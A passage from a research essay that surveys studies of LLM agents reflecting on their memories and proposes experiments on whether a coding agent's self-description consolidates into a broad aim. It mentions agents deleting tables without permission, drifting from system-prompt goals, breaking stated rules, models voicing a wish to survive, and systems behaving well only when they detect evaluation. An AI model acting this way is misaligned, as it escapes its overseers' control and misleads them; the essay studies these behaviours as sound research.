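Whether a model stopped revising depended more on the model than on its assigned goal. Both Claude models said they were finished in all 18 of their runs, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in one of its nine runs, and it was still revising at the end of a run that Stroganov let continue for 101 rounds. It is hard to generalize about what reflection does to agents because the same procedure produced a short creed, a growing list and a cycle of revisions that had not ended.

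Stroganov also checked whether the revisions affected the models' answers. For a sample of revisions from runs in which models tried to make themselves better, the same model answered a test question under the old prompt and the new one. It then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced each. If its verdict changed when the order of the answers was reversed, Stroganov counted the answers as indistinguishable.

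| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' gains came from their first revision, when they went from having no prompt to having one. GPT-4o's result supports the skeptics most clearly, since it rewrote its self-description repeatedly without any detectable improvement in its answers. However, the judge compared the quality of answers, so the test could miss changes in priorities. It might rate two answers as equally good even if one waited for permission and the other deleted the table. These models also had no history of work to reflect on, so their self-descriptions did not have to explain any past conflicts.

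### Whether an edited description changes later behavior

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested the link between self-description and behavior more directly, although Tallam, not the agent, edited the description. The edits changed the agent's instructions from being careful and aware of uncertainty to being concise and decisive, with few caveats. GPT-4.1 mini then answered five difficult workplace questions, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information, and a second model scored the answers.

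| Condition | Strength of the edited style | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The edit alone had a large effect, which supports the possibility that an agent will obey a shallow summary of itself if the summary is specific enough to follow. Restoring the original text removed only part of that effect. The share that remained was

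(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Tallam interprets this as a ratchet, in which a new self-description shapes the agent's memories, and the memories keep shaping its behavior after the description is gone. If this is right, an engineer who deleted the coding agent's note about long-term health might find that the agent kept restructuring modules. But the memories came from interactions with users who rewarded speed and confidence, so an agent with the original description might also read them and sensibly conclude that these users want quick answers. Tallam did not give these memories to an agent whose description had never changed, so we can't tell how much of the lasting effect came from the edit.

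In a follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Tallam replaced the memories with 50 generic technical questions and answers and measured how far the agents' answers moved from the originals. Almost 80% of the shift in meaning remained after Tallam restored the description. This result is also hard to interpret, because the 50 stored answers were short and may have taught the models to be brief. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at the start and 575 after the restoration. Tallam acknowledges that any change to a model's input might cause shifts like this.

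Recent evidence suggests that we can't rely on agents to describe their own behavior, which makes consolidation harder to study. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between a model's predictions of its behavior in described situations and what it did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models about 23 of their habits in everyday tasks, and their answers only partly matched the habits researchers had observed. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models said in every run that they were strongly committed to following their rules, then broke them in about 3% to 6% of runs. An agent with detailed logs has better evidence about itself than these models did, so its self-description could be more accurate, but we would still have to check it against the agent's behavior.

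### Agents with memory and nothing to do

A standing aim should be easiest to see when nobody has given the agent a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a persistent memory and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles and ended each cycle by writing itself a private note for the next. It could also message a human operator, who replied but assigned no tasks.

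The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and worked on it methodically. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophized about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in every run, Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophized, and Grok 4 followed a different pattern each time. One o3 agent spent all ten cycles on ant colonies. It invented an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones, analyzed the mathematics, wrote the code and then found four bugs in it.

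The experiment shows that an agent can choose an objective and pursue it through several stages without a user asking for it. But the instructions described the agent as designed for exploration and told it to choose what to explore, and it could see its full history in every cycle. The experiment didn't test whether the agent would keep its objective if someone gave it other work. The agents' choices also seem to reflect their training, since some models did much the same thing in every run. So the study provides some evidence that agents can choose their own goals, but little evidence that reflection unified their habits.

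The clearest exception is a run of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent merged its separate notes on its purpose, curiosity, environment and the idea of emergence into a single statement of identity. It then tested this self-model by predicting that its next action would be to message the operator about predictability. Instead, it began the next cycle by rereading the self-model. The agent concluded that it had still acted in line with its nature, because consulting itself first was typical of it.

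The self-description had become unified, but it didn't help the agent predict its own actions, and the agent could reconcile it with the opposite result. The coding agent's note about long-term health has the same weakness. The agent later made a more modest prediction about the type of action it would take next, so it did learn something from its mistake.

*OpenLife* (2026) kept six agents running on the chat platform Discord, where they could talk to people and to each other. The agents mostly reacted to messages and started so little on their own that the researchers changed the agents' software and told them they were artificial life. The agents became more different from one another over time. This is compatible with each agent becoming more unified, but it could also have happened because each agent had different conversations.

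### Carrying on what the record shows

An agent's memory contains a record of its conduct as well as its conclusions, and the record can steer it without any reflection. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told an agent to maximize profits, while messages from stakeholders urged it to invest in environmentally friendly companies instead. Menon and colleagues measured drift at each step as

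GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

An agent that holds $80 of every $100 in profitable stocks and $20 in environmental ones has a drift of 0.2. Drift is 0 if the agent fully obeys the goal and 1 if it abandons the goal completely.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o mini drifted, but the drift of all the newer models stayed at or near 0. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o mini's 30 steps and continue for ten more. This time, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also drifted. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to it.

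In a harder version, the agent had to pursue low emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini ran the agent until ten steps after the switch, when another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a drift score of 0 within ten steps. The other models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they had inherited. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from reluctance to undo earlier decisions rather than from adopting a new goal.

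In the most relevant test for an agent that reads its own logs, each run used the same model throughout. The model maximized profit for 15 steps, then Menon and colleagues changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Sonnet 4.5 did much better when it reasoned first.

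These results show imitation rather than unification. Some of the agents continued the pattern in front of them, and none wrote reflections or reconciled anything. If the coding agent wrote "always ask before deleting" at the top of its file, but its log contained 30 deletions without permission, a model like the ones that failed to switch might follow the log. A log full of restructuring could also lead to more restructuring, which from the outside would look as if the agent had adopted a broad aim.

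But imitation isn't inevitable. Menon and colleagues ran similar experiments in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over a bad record, and the researchers suggest that the simpler task may have made the right action clearer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strong results for GPT-5.1 suggest that better training can help.

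### A return to the trained character

When an agent's self-description does become simpler or more principled, the change may have little to do with the agent's experience. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this could happen. It develops the role-play theory of Shanahan and colleagues but gives one character a special role. In this account, a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the product behaves.

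This could explain why ruthless characters in the desert added kind rules. Haiku 4.5 plays a raider or a poisoner because it is instructed to, but Anthropic trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Some of that trained character may come through when it is prompted to reflect on whether it has changed. The many rules against self-deception could have the same source. In Stroganov's experiment, every model endorsed honesty, clarity and curiosity in most of its runs, and these values were already present in the first version the models wrote. Five of the models also named their values without any rewriting. The prompts each of these models later wrote resembled its own original values more closely than any other model's.

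Agents may never fully take on an assigned character. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated agents cultural values and checked whether the agents expressed those values in conversation. Agents more often failed to adopt the values at the start than lost them later, and agents assigned self-expression values were more likely to stay faithful to them. If the same was true in the desert, some characters who seemed to reform may never have been very ruthless.

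A different explanation also fits the persona account. Marks and colleagues point out that a model may be simulating a whole story as well as a character, and that the story might have its own arc. Stories often feature a ruthless survivor who looks back on a hard life in the desert and has a change of heart. If the model is following that kind of story, the kind rules would come from the genre, and the same agent might not show them in an office. Ng and colleagues mention the desert setting as a possible cause, but they haven't yet run the comparison without assigned characters that would help to separate these explanations.

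If the coding agent were returning to the Assistant, "I protect the long-term health of this codebase" would express the conscientiousness it was trained to have. Copies with very different logs would then tend to write much the same self-description. This would be reassuring in one respect, because tests before release could reveal where reflection was likely to lead.

The persona account also lends some support to the idea of unification, because it explains how a few narrow actions could lead to a broad change in character. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed hostility towards people in unrelated conversations. According to Marks and colleagues, this happens because the training is evidence about the Assistant's character, and someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. If users explicitly ask for insecure code during training, the broader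 hostility doesn't appear, since writing the code is then just helpful. An agent that rereads its own conduct might draw similar conclusions without any training. After reading a record of a dozen deletions, the model might continue in the role of a bold engineer and become bold about security and billing as well, which would be real unification.

Having one trained character doesn't guarantee coherence. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning, called it incorrect in its answer, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to combine contradictory ideas of how the Assistant would respond. They are also unsure how completely the persona account explains AI behavior, and think it could become less useful as developers do more later-stage training.

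### Summaries that lose the exceptions

A self-description can also become more unified because each rewrite drops some details. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, use the term "semantic drift" for the gradual distortion of stored knowledge through repeated summarizing. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often the drift happens.

Suppose a coding agent's file contains one general sentence and ten exceptions, such as asking before it deletes billing tables. The memory software rewrites the file every week, and each exception has a 10% chance of being dropped in each rewrite. After 20 weeks, each exception has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of remaining, so on average about one of the ten is left. The general sentence is likely to survive because almost every episode seems to illustrate it. Someone comparing the first and last files would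 see many rules reduced to little more than one, even though the agent never considered how the rules conflicted.

*Use and Disuse* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an agent that does simulated housework. A memory about using a desk lamp began as a specific procedure. Tasks with different objects then added support for it, but later versions of the memory no longer listed those objects. A memory about a remote control first recorded where the agent had put it, then became an item in a list of completed tasks, and finally lost its details. Dropping details is useful for an agent that needs to find lamps, but risky for one that must remember exceptions that protect someone's data.

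Summarizing can also create unjustified general rules. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that models grouped episodes that had little in common and drew lessons from them. In one test, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell sharply as it kept consolidating its experience of 19 puzzles that it could solve every time without a memory. On a simulated shopping task, raw records of past attempts worked better than the lessons distilled from them.

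Rewriting doesn't always lose information. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent that rewrote its text memory recalled 76% of what it was tested on at the end, compared with 14% for an agent that didn't. But this measured recall, and an agent could remember most facts and still lose the few exceptions that matter in a conflict case.

Losing an exception from the file doesn't remove the habit behind it. The coding agent's weights stay the same, so it might still ask first when it sees a billing table, even though the file no longer tells it to. The file would then look more unified than the agent's behavior. But if the agent follows the file closely, the missing exception could change what it does, and a careless summary would have given it a broader aim that neither the agent nor anyone else chose.

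## Observations that would tell the two views apart

A coding agent that reflects on its work for a year could end up in one of four ways. It may have combined its habits into a broader aim, or reflected so shallowly that its behavior still varies with the context. It may have returned to the character its developers trained. Or it may describe itself more coherently but behave as it did before. The table shows what to expect in each case if the agent's weights stay fixed and its work log stays in memory.

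| | Consolidation | Shallow reflection | Return to the trained character | Tidier self-description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency on new conflict cases | Rises, even in kinds of work the agent never reviewed | Barely changes | Rises | Barely changes |
| Order of past episodes | Early episodes may decide which aim forms, and the aim then lasts | Conduct follows recent episodes | Hardly matters | Affects the wording of the file but not conduct |
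| Deleting the stored reflection | Old conflicts return, at least partly | Little changes | Old conflicts return, but a file written by a copy with no work history settles them just as well | Little changes |
| Unfamiliar tasks | The aim guides choices where it is relevant | Each task brings out its own habits | The agent acts like the trained assistant, whatever its history | The agent mentions the aim and acts as before |
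| New means and costs | The agent looks for other ways to achieve the aim and gives something up for it | Only for the user's task | Only as much as a fresh copy would | None for the stated aim |

The results of deleting the file are the hardest to interpret. If the aim exists only in the file, deletion should remove the aim, unless the agent keeps imitating its own log, as in Tallam's ratchet. A glib summary counts as consolidation if the agent follows it.

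### Predicting choices the agent hasn't made yet

Suppose researchers write 240 conflict cases for the coding agent, 80 for each pair of its three heuristics. In one case the agent can either ask before deleting a table or meet the deadline, and in another it can either patch a crash quickly or clean up the module.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) provide a template for writing such cases. They gave agents 12 coding requests in random order, along with a standing rule that favored one value over another, such as speed over security. A program searched the finished code for a line that showed which value the agent had chosen, so every choice had a clear result. When comments in the code argued for security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the speed rule in every run by the ninth request. It was much less likely to break a rule that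 favored security, and the researchers read this asymmetry as a sign of what the model prefers.

All three value pairs involved security or privacy, so we don't know whether deadlines and tidiness would produce such clear patterns. A second model, which looked only for deliberate violations, also disagreed with the program in some runs without any pressure, so some of the apparent choices were probably mistakes.

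For the coding agent, the program could check whether the agent asked for permission before the deletion, whether the release went out on time, and how many lines the agent changed beyond the ones the user mentioned. The researchers would then find which of the six possible rankings of the three heuristics fits the most choices in half the cases. The score is the share of choices in the other half that this ranking predicts correctly.

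Splitting the cases matters because any ranking fits the cases used to choose it better than it fits new ones. With 40 cases per pair in each half, an agent that chose by coin flip would match the ranking that best fits the first half about 56% of the time in that half, but 50% of the time in the second.

Even 50% may be the wrong score to beat if something other than the agent's priorities makes its choices predictable. Ajayi and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the steps of their ladders 200 times and refitting their model each time. The model scored 91.8% on held-out choices with the steps in their real order. With the steps shuffled, it still scored 66.4%, above the 50% expected by chance, because some alternatives were easy to beat whatever the step. The coding experiment would need a similar shuffle of the labels "deadline", "asking" and "cleaning up".

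### Five ways to spend the same year

Twenty copies of the agent in each of five groups would take the test, do 400 ordinary tasks, and take the test again. The harness would restore each copy's memory after every test case, so that the test didn't become part of its history. All the copies could search their logs. The groups would differ as follows:

- Own reflections: after every 20 tasks, the agent reviews its conduct and writes a page about itself, which it reads at the start of each later task.
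- No reflection: the agent has only its log.
- Neutral summary: the agent reads a page of the same length about the codebase, with nothing in it about the agent.
- Another agent's history: the agent reviews the log of an agent that always put deadlines first, presented as its own log.
- A prompt that doesn't invite change: the agent writes down what happened and what would help next time, and nobody asks who it is or whether it has changed.

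The neutral summary controls for the effect that any extra text can have on an agent. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience, and checked whether these distorted the settings the models chose when calling tools for unrelated jobs. The rate of degraded settings was 0.38 to 0.83 with those memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. This also complicates the test of unfamiliar tasks, because a note can affect new work simply because it affects everything the agent does. The researchers should therefore include tasks where the agent's aim is irrelevant. If an agent asked to translate an error message restructures a module, the note is affecting work it has no bearing on.

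The group without reflection should take the second test twice, to show how much the agent's choices vary between identical runs. In *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model chose moves in Gomoku, a board game in which five stones in a row win. Two runs with an empty memory chose different moves on 46.7% of 1,756 positions from recorded games. When the model read reflections on its earlier games, between 59.8% and 78.2% of its moves differed from those it made with an empty memory. Without the 46.7% baseline, a reader would greatly overestimate the effect of reflection.

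The reflections also raised the share of good moves, for a disappointing reason. A good move has to be legal, so

P(good) = P(legal) × P(good | legal).

With an empty memory this was 0.498 × 0.160, or about 8.0%. With one set of reflections it was 0.835 × 0.123, or about 10.3%. The model broke the rules less often, but its legal moves were slightly worse. A coding agent could similarly become more predictable because it stopped making mistakes in its requests for permission, even though its priorities hadn't changed. The score should therefore leave out cases where the agent tried an option and failed to carry it out.

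Researchers can isolate the page's effect by changing only the page. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes a strict version of this test for robots. Two different histories lead to the same present situation. The researchers verify that the robot's inputs are identical except for the memory, then query it once with each memory, using the same random seed. A coding agent is easier to test this way because researchers can copy its repository, request and clock exactly.

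### What the results might look like

All the numbers in the next table are invented. They assume that every group scored 58% before the 400 tasks.

| Invented result after 20 reviews | Consolidation | Shallow reflection | Return to the trained character | Tidier self-description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no reflection | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Score with a neutral summary | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
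| Score with own reflections | 84% | 64% | 84% | 63% |
| Score with a prompt that doesn't invite change | 80% | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| Score after reviewing the other agent's log | 82% | 64% | 84% | 63% |
| Copies that put deadlines first after reviewing that log | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Separate rules left in the agent's own file | 3 | 30 | 3 | 3 |

With 120 test cases, chance alone could easily move one copy's score by 4 or 5 points, so a difference of a point or two isn't evidence of a real effect. The gap between 63% and 84% is the effect of reflecting, beyond that of having something extra to read.

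Consolidation and a return to the trained character both give a score of 84%, so researchers would need the borrowed log to tell them apart. If the agent builds its aim out of its history, a log full of met deadlines should produce an agent that puts deadlines first. If it returns to being a careful assistant, it should put asking first, whatever the log contains. Menon and colleagues found that some models carry on another agent's pattern, so researchers would also have to give the borrowed log to 20 copies that don't reflect. If 16 of those copies also put deadlines first, imitation would explain the result.

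The prompt row is less certain. Asking the agent who it has become seems likely to bring out its trained character, so the invented score is lower without that question. But a strongly trained character might appear anyway.

An agent's behavior is just as inconsistent after shallow reflection as after reflection that only tidies its self-description, so the two can be told apart only by reading the agent's file. After shallow reflection, the file is still a long list of specific lessons. In the other case, it has shrunk to three fine-sounding sentences that don't affect what the agent does.

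A single ranking also predicts poorly what an agent with a local exception will do, such as one that always asks before acting in database work but otherwise meets its deadlines. Fitting a separate ranking for each kind of work would reveal such exceptions. If the separate rankings predict 88% of choices and the single ranking predicts 66%, the agent has learned local exceptions. If they predict 85% and 84% respectively, its priorities are the same across all kinds of work.

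A broad aim such as "I protect the long-term health of this codebase" may not rank the habits. So engineers who know the code, but haven't seen the agent's choices, should read the agent's file and predict what it chooses in the test cases. If their predictions are much more accurate than those based on the ranking, the aim is probably guiding the agent. If they can do no better than guess, the aim is too vague to guide anyone.

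### Taking away the usual means

Even a score of 100% wouldn't show that the agent pursues a goal, because an agent that reliably follows a rule could also reach it. The scores measure which habit prevails, and in every case the agent chooses between two actions it is given.

Psychologists have a similar problem with rats. Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that a rat pressing a lever for food may be after the food or may be acting out of habit. To find out which, experimenters give the rat the same food away from the lever and then make it ill, so that it comes to dislike the food. Then they let it press the lever again, with no food coming out. The rat presses less if it was pressing to get the food, but if it was acting out of habit, it keeps pressing even though it would refuse to eat the food. Habits also depend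 more on the surroundings than goal-directed actions do.

*Discovering Agents* offers a definition that fits this test. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. For a copy with the note about long-term health, researchers could make four changes during tasks in which no user has mentioned the health of the code:

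- Block the usual means. The agent normally restructures a messy module when it opens one, so they remove its permission to edit that module. An agent with a goal might write a test that exposes the fault, or report it to the owner.
- Remove the cue. Nothing messy appears on the screen, but a notice in the project's documents states that a library the software depends on will get no more security fixes after March.
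- Add a cost. The repair uses up half of the computing budget the agent needs for the user's task.
- Remove the value of the outcome. The agent learns that the company will throw the module away on Friday. If it cares about the code's future it should stop tidying that module, while a habit of tidying would continue.

A capable agent will find more alternatives than a weak one, whatever it wants. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) handles this by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities, on a scale where 0 is random performance and 1 is full use. An adapted version for the coding agent could be

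(result with the note − result without it) / (result when a user asks − result without it).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent finds another way in 4 of 20 blocked cases without the note, 10 with it, and 16 when a user explicitly asks it to protect the code. The score is (10 − 4) / (16 − 4) = 0.5, so the note produces half the increase that a direct request does. A copy that reached 84% on the conflict cases but scored 0 on this measure would be consistent without pursuing the outcome.

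Testing the agent with tools that no longer serve a purpose would also help. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a small OpenAI model in grid mazes. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A clean-up script that no longer does anything could play the same role as the useless key. If the agent keeps running the script, at least part of its tidying is a response to things that look like tidying.

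Failing these tests wouldn't prove that the agent has only habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions look like habits if the experimenter fails to make the outcome undesirable. An agent that doesn't believe the module will disappear on Friday has good reason to keep tidying it, so researchers should check that its plans take the module's removal into account. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, say that calling an action a habit requires positive evidence that the cue controls it. To test this in the coding agent, researchers would bring back the messy module and see whether the tidying returns.

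### Herd's proposal and his session with Claude

In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd proposes a more direct approach of getting models to reason about their goals and then measuring changes in both their stated beliefs and their behavior. Researchers would vary the model, conversation length, task type and prompts. The first experiments might only look for conditions under which a model states that its goals have changed.

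Current models may not reason deeply about this on their own, so Herd suggests simulating the worst case by having a second model insert leading questions, ethical paradoxes or hostile arguments into the agent's context.

He tried this by hand in a session of leading questions with Claude Opus 4.1. He ran the session only once, so that he couldn't pick the best of several, and he waited until he had finished his own arguments because he distrusts ideas that come from language models. He told Claude that the future scenario was hypothetical, since he also distrusts claims to have fooled leading models into believing invented situations. Claude seemed to him able to follow all the considerations in his article and produce many of them independently. It needed prodding, which he attributes partly to its training to give short answers.

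The session shows that a model from 2025 could follow the argument, but not that an agent would find it during ordinary work, because Herd supplied so much of it. A larger experiment should include questions that lead the other way, for example towards the conclusion that serving users is all the agent needs. If models accept whichever conclusion the questions lead to, the experiment has measured how easily they are persuaded. The coding tests would then show whether any of the conclusions affect later work when nobody is asking questions.

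Herd also mentions cases from ordinary use in early 2025, when some versions of ChatGPT began to call themselves Nova, claim to be conscious and state that they wanted to survive. Herd describes these cases as anecdotes and notes that the changes didn't seem to come from reasoning about goals in particular. They still give some reason to doubt that reflection always leads back to the trained assistant.

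### The controls missing from the desert

The desert simulation by Ng and colleagues needs several of the same comparisons, which they list themselves. Running agents without an assigned character would show which revisions come from the model and its setting. Giving agents plenty of water, or nothing to do, would show whether self-descriptions change at the same rate without pressure to survive. Leaving the original profile out of the reflection prompt would show whether agents write about change because they see an old self next to a new one. Ng and colleagues also want more repetitions, other models, independent people to classify the new rules, and tests of behavior outside the simulation.

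Tests outside the simulation matter most for the dispute about consolidation. If reflection has consolidated a raider agent's goals, an agent that writes a rule against harming the weak should treat a weak stranger differently in a new setting. If it doesn't, the other controls can only help explain why its wording changed.

Ng and colleagues also plan to compare a sudden water shortage with a gradual one, to find out whether the path affects which moral limits survive. A cleaner version of this test could use two copies of the coding agent. Both would review the same 40 episodes, one with the deleted tables at the beginning and the other with them at the end. If both reach the same priorities, the order didn't matter. Another pair, given different episodes, would show whether the history mattered at all.

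### Results that could mislead

A model that recognizes a test may be more careful than it is on ordinary tasks. If it is equally careful in all five groups, the differences between groups are still informative. But reflection might also make an agent better at spotting tests. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with misaligned goals could behave well in an evaluation whenever that served its goals. A partial remedy is to score the conflicts that arise naturally in the 400 ordinary tasks and check whether they show the same ranking.

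Prompts can suggest an answer without anyone intending it. In the desert, the standing instructions told agents to "become whoever you become", while the reflection message described no change as "the expected outcome". These push in opposite directions, and nobody can say which had more effect. Small differences in wording can matter a lot. When Menon and colleagues tested models that had taken over a drifting investment fund, GPT-5 mini had trouble following its goal fully until the prompt explicitly told it to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held. Researchers should try several reflection prompts, including one that hints that experienced agents become more rule-bound, and see whether the agents' conclusions follow the hint.

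Some agents may disappear before they reflect, and the survivors may be unusual. Mire, the one desert character with no moral limits, survived four of its nine runs, while only about 5% of the helpful characters survived. The same could happen in a company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 20 copies usually ask before deleting and 10 usually don't, and the company shuts down 8 of the second group after complaints. Ten of the remaining 12 copies usually ask first, so the share of cautious copies has risen from 50% to 83% even though no copy has changed its habits. Researchers should therefore test every copy at fixed times, as Ng and colleagues did with self-descriptions in their later runs, and include the last result from each copy that was lost.

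If nothing changes, the model may have been too weak to reflect usefully. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models on their own reflections, found that reflection and memory usually helped, but it warns that when a model reflects poorly, a lasting memory can pass on its early mistakes. The coding experiment needs some copies whose file contains a clear aim written by a person. If even that aim doesn't affect their choices, the agent is ignoring its file, and the experiment can't show what would happen to an agent that reads it properly.

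The run may also be too short, since 400 similar tasks might never produce enough varied conflicts to make a list of exceptions unmanageable. Longer records exist. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes of character in coding agents, draws on 57 recorded sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. Researchers could give an agent longer and longer histories, up to several years' worth of work, and see whether its score on new conflict cases starts to rise. If the score stayed flat at every length, even though the agents with a hand-written aim had followed that aim, that would be strong evidence for the skeptics.
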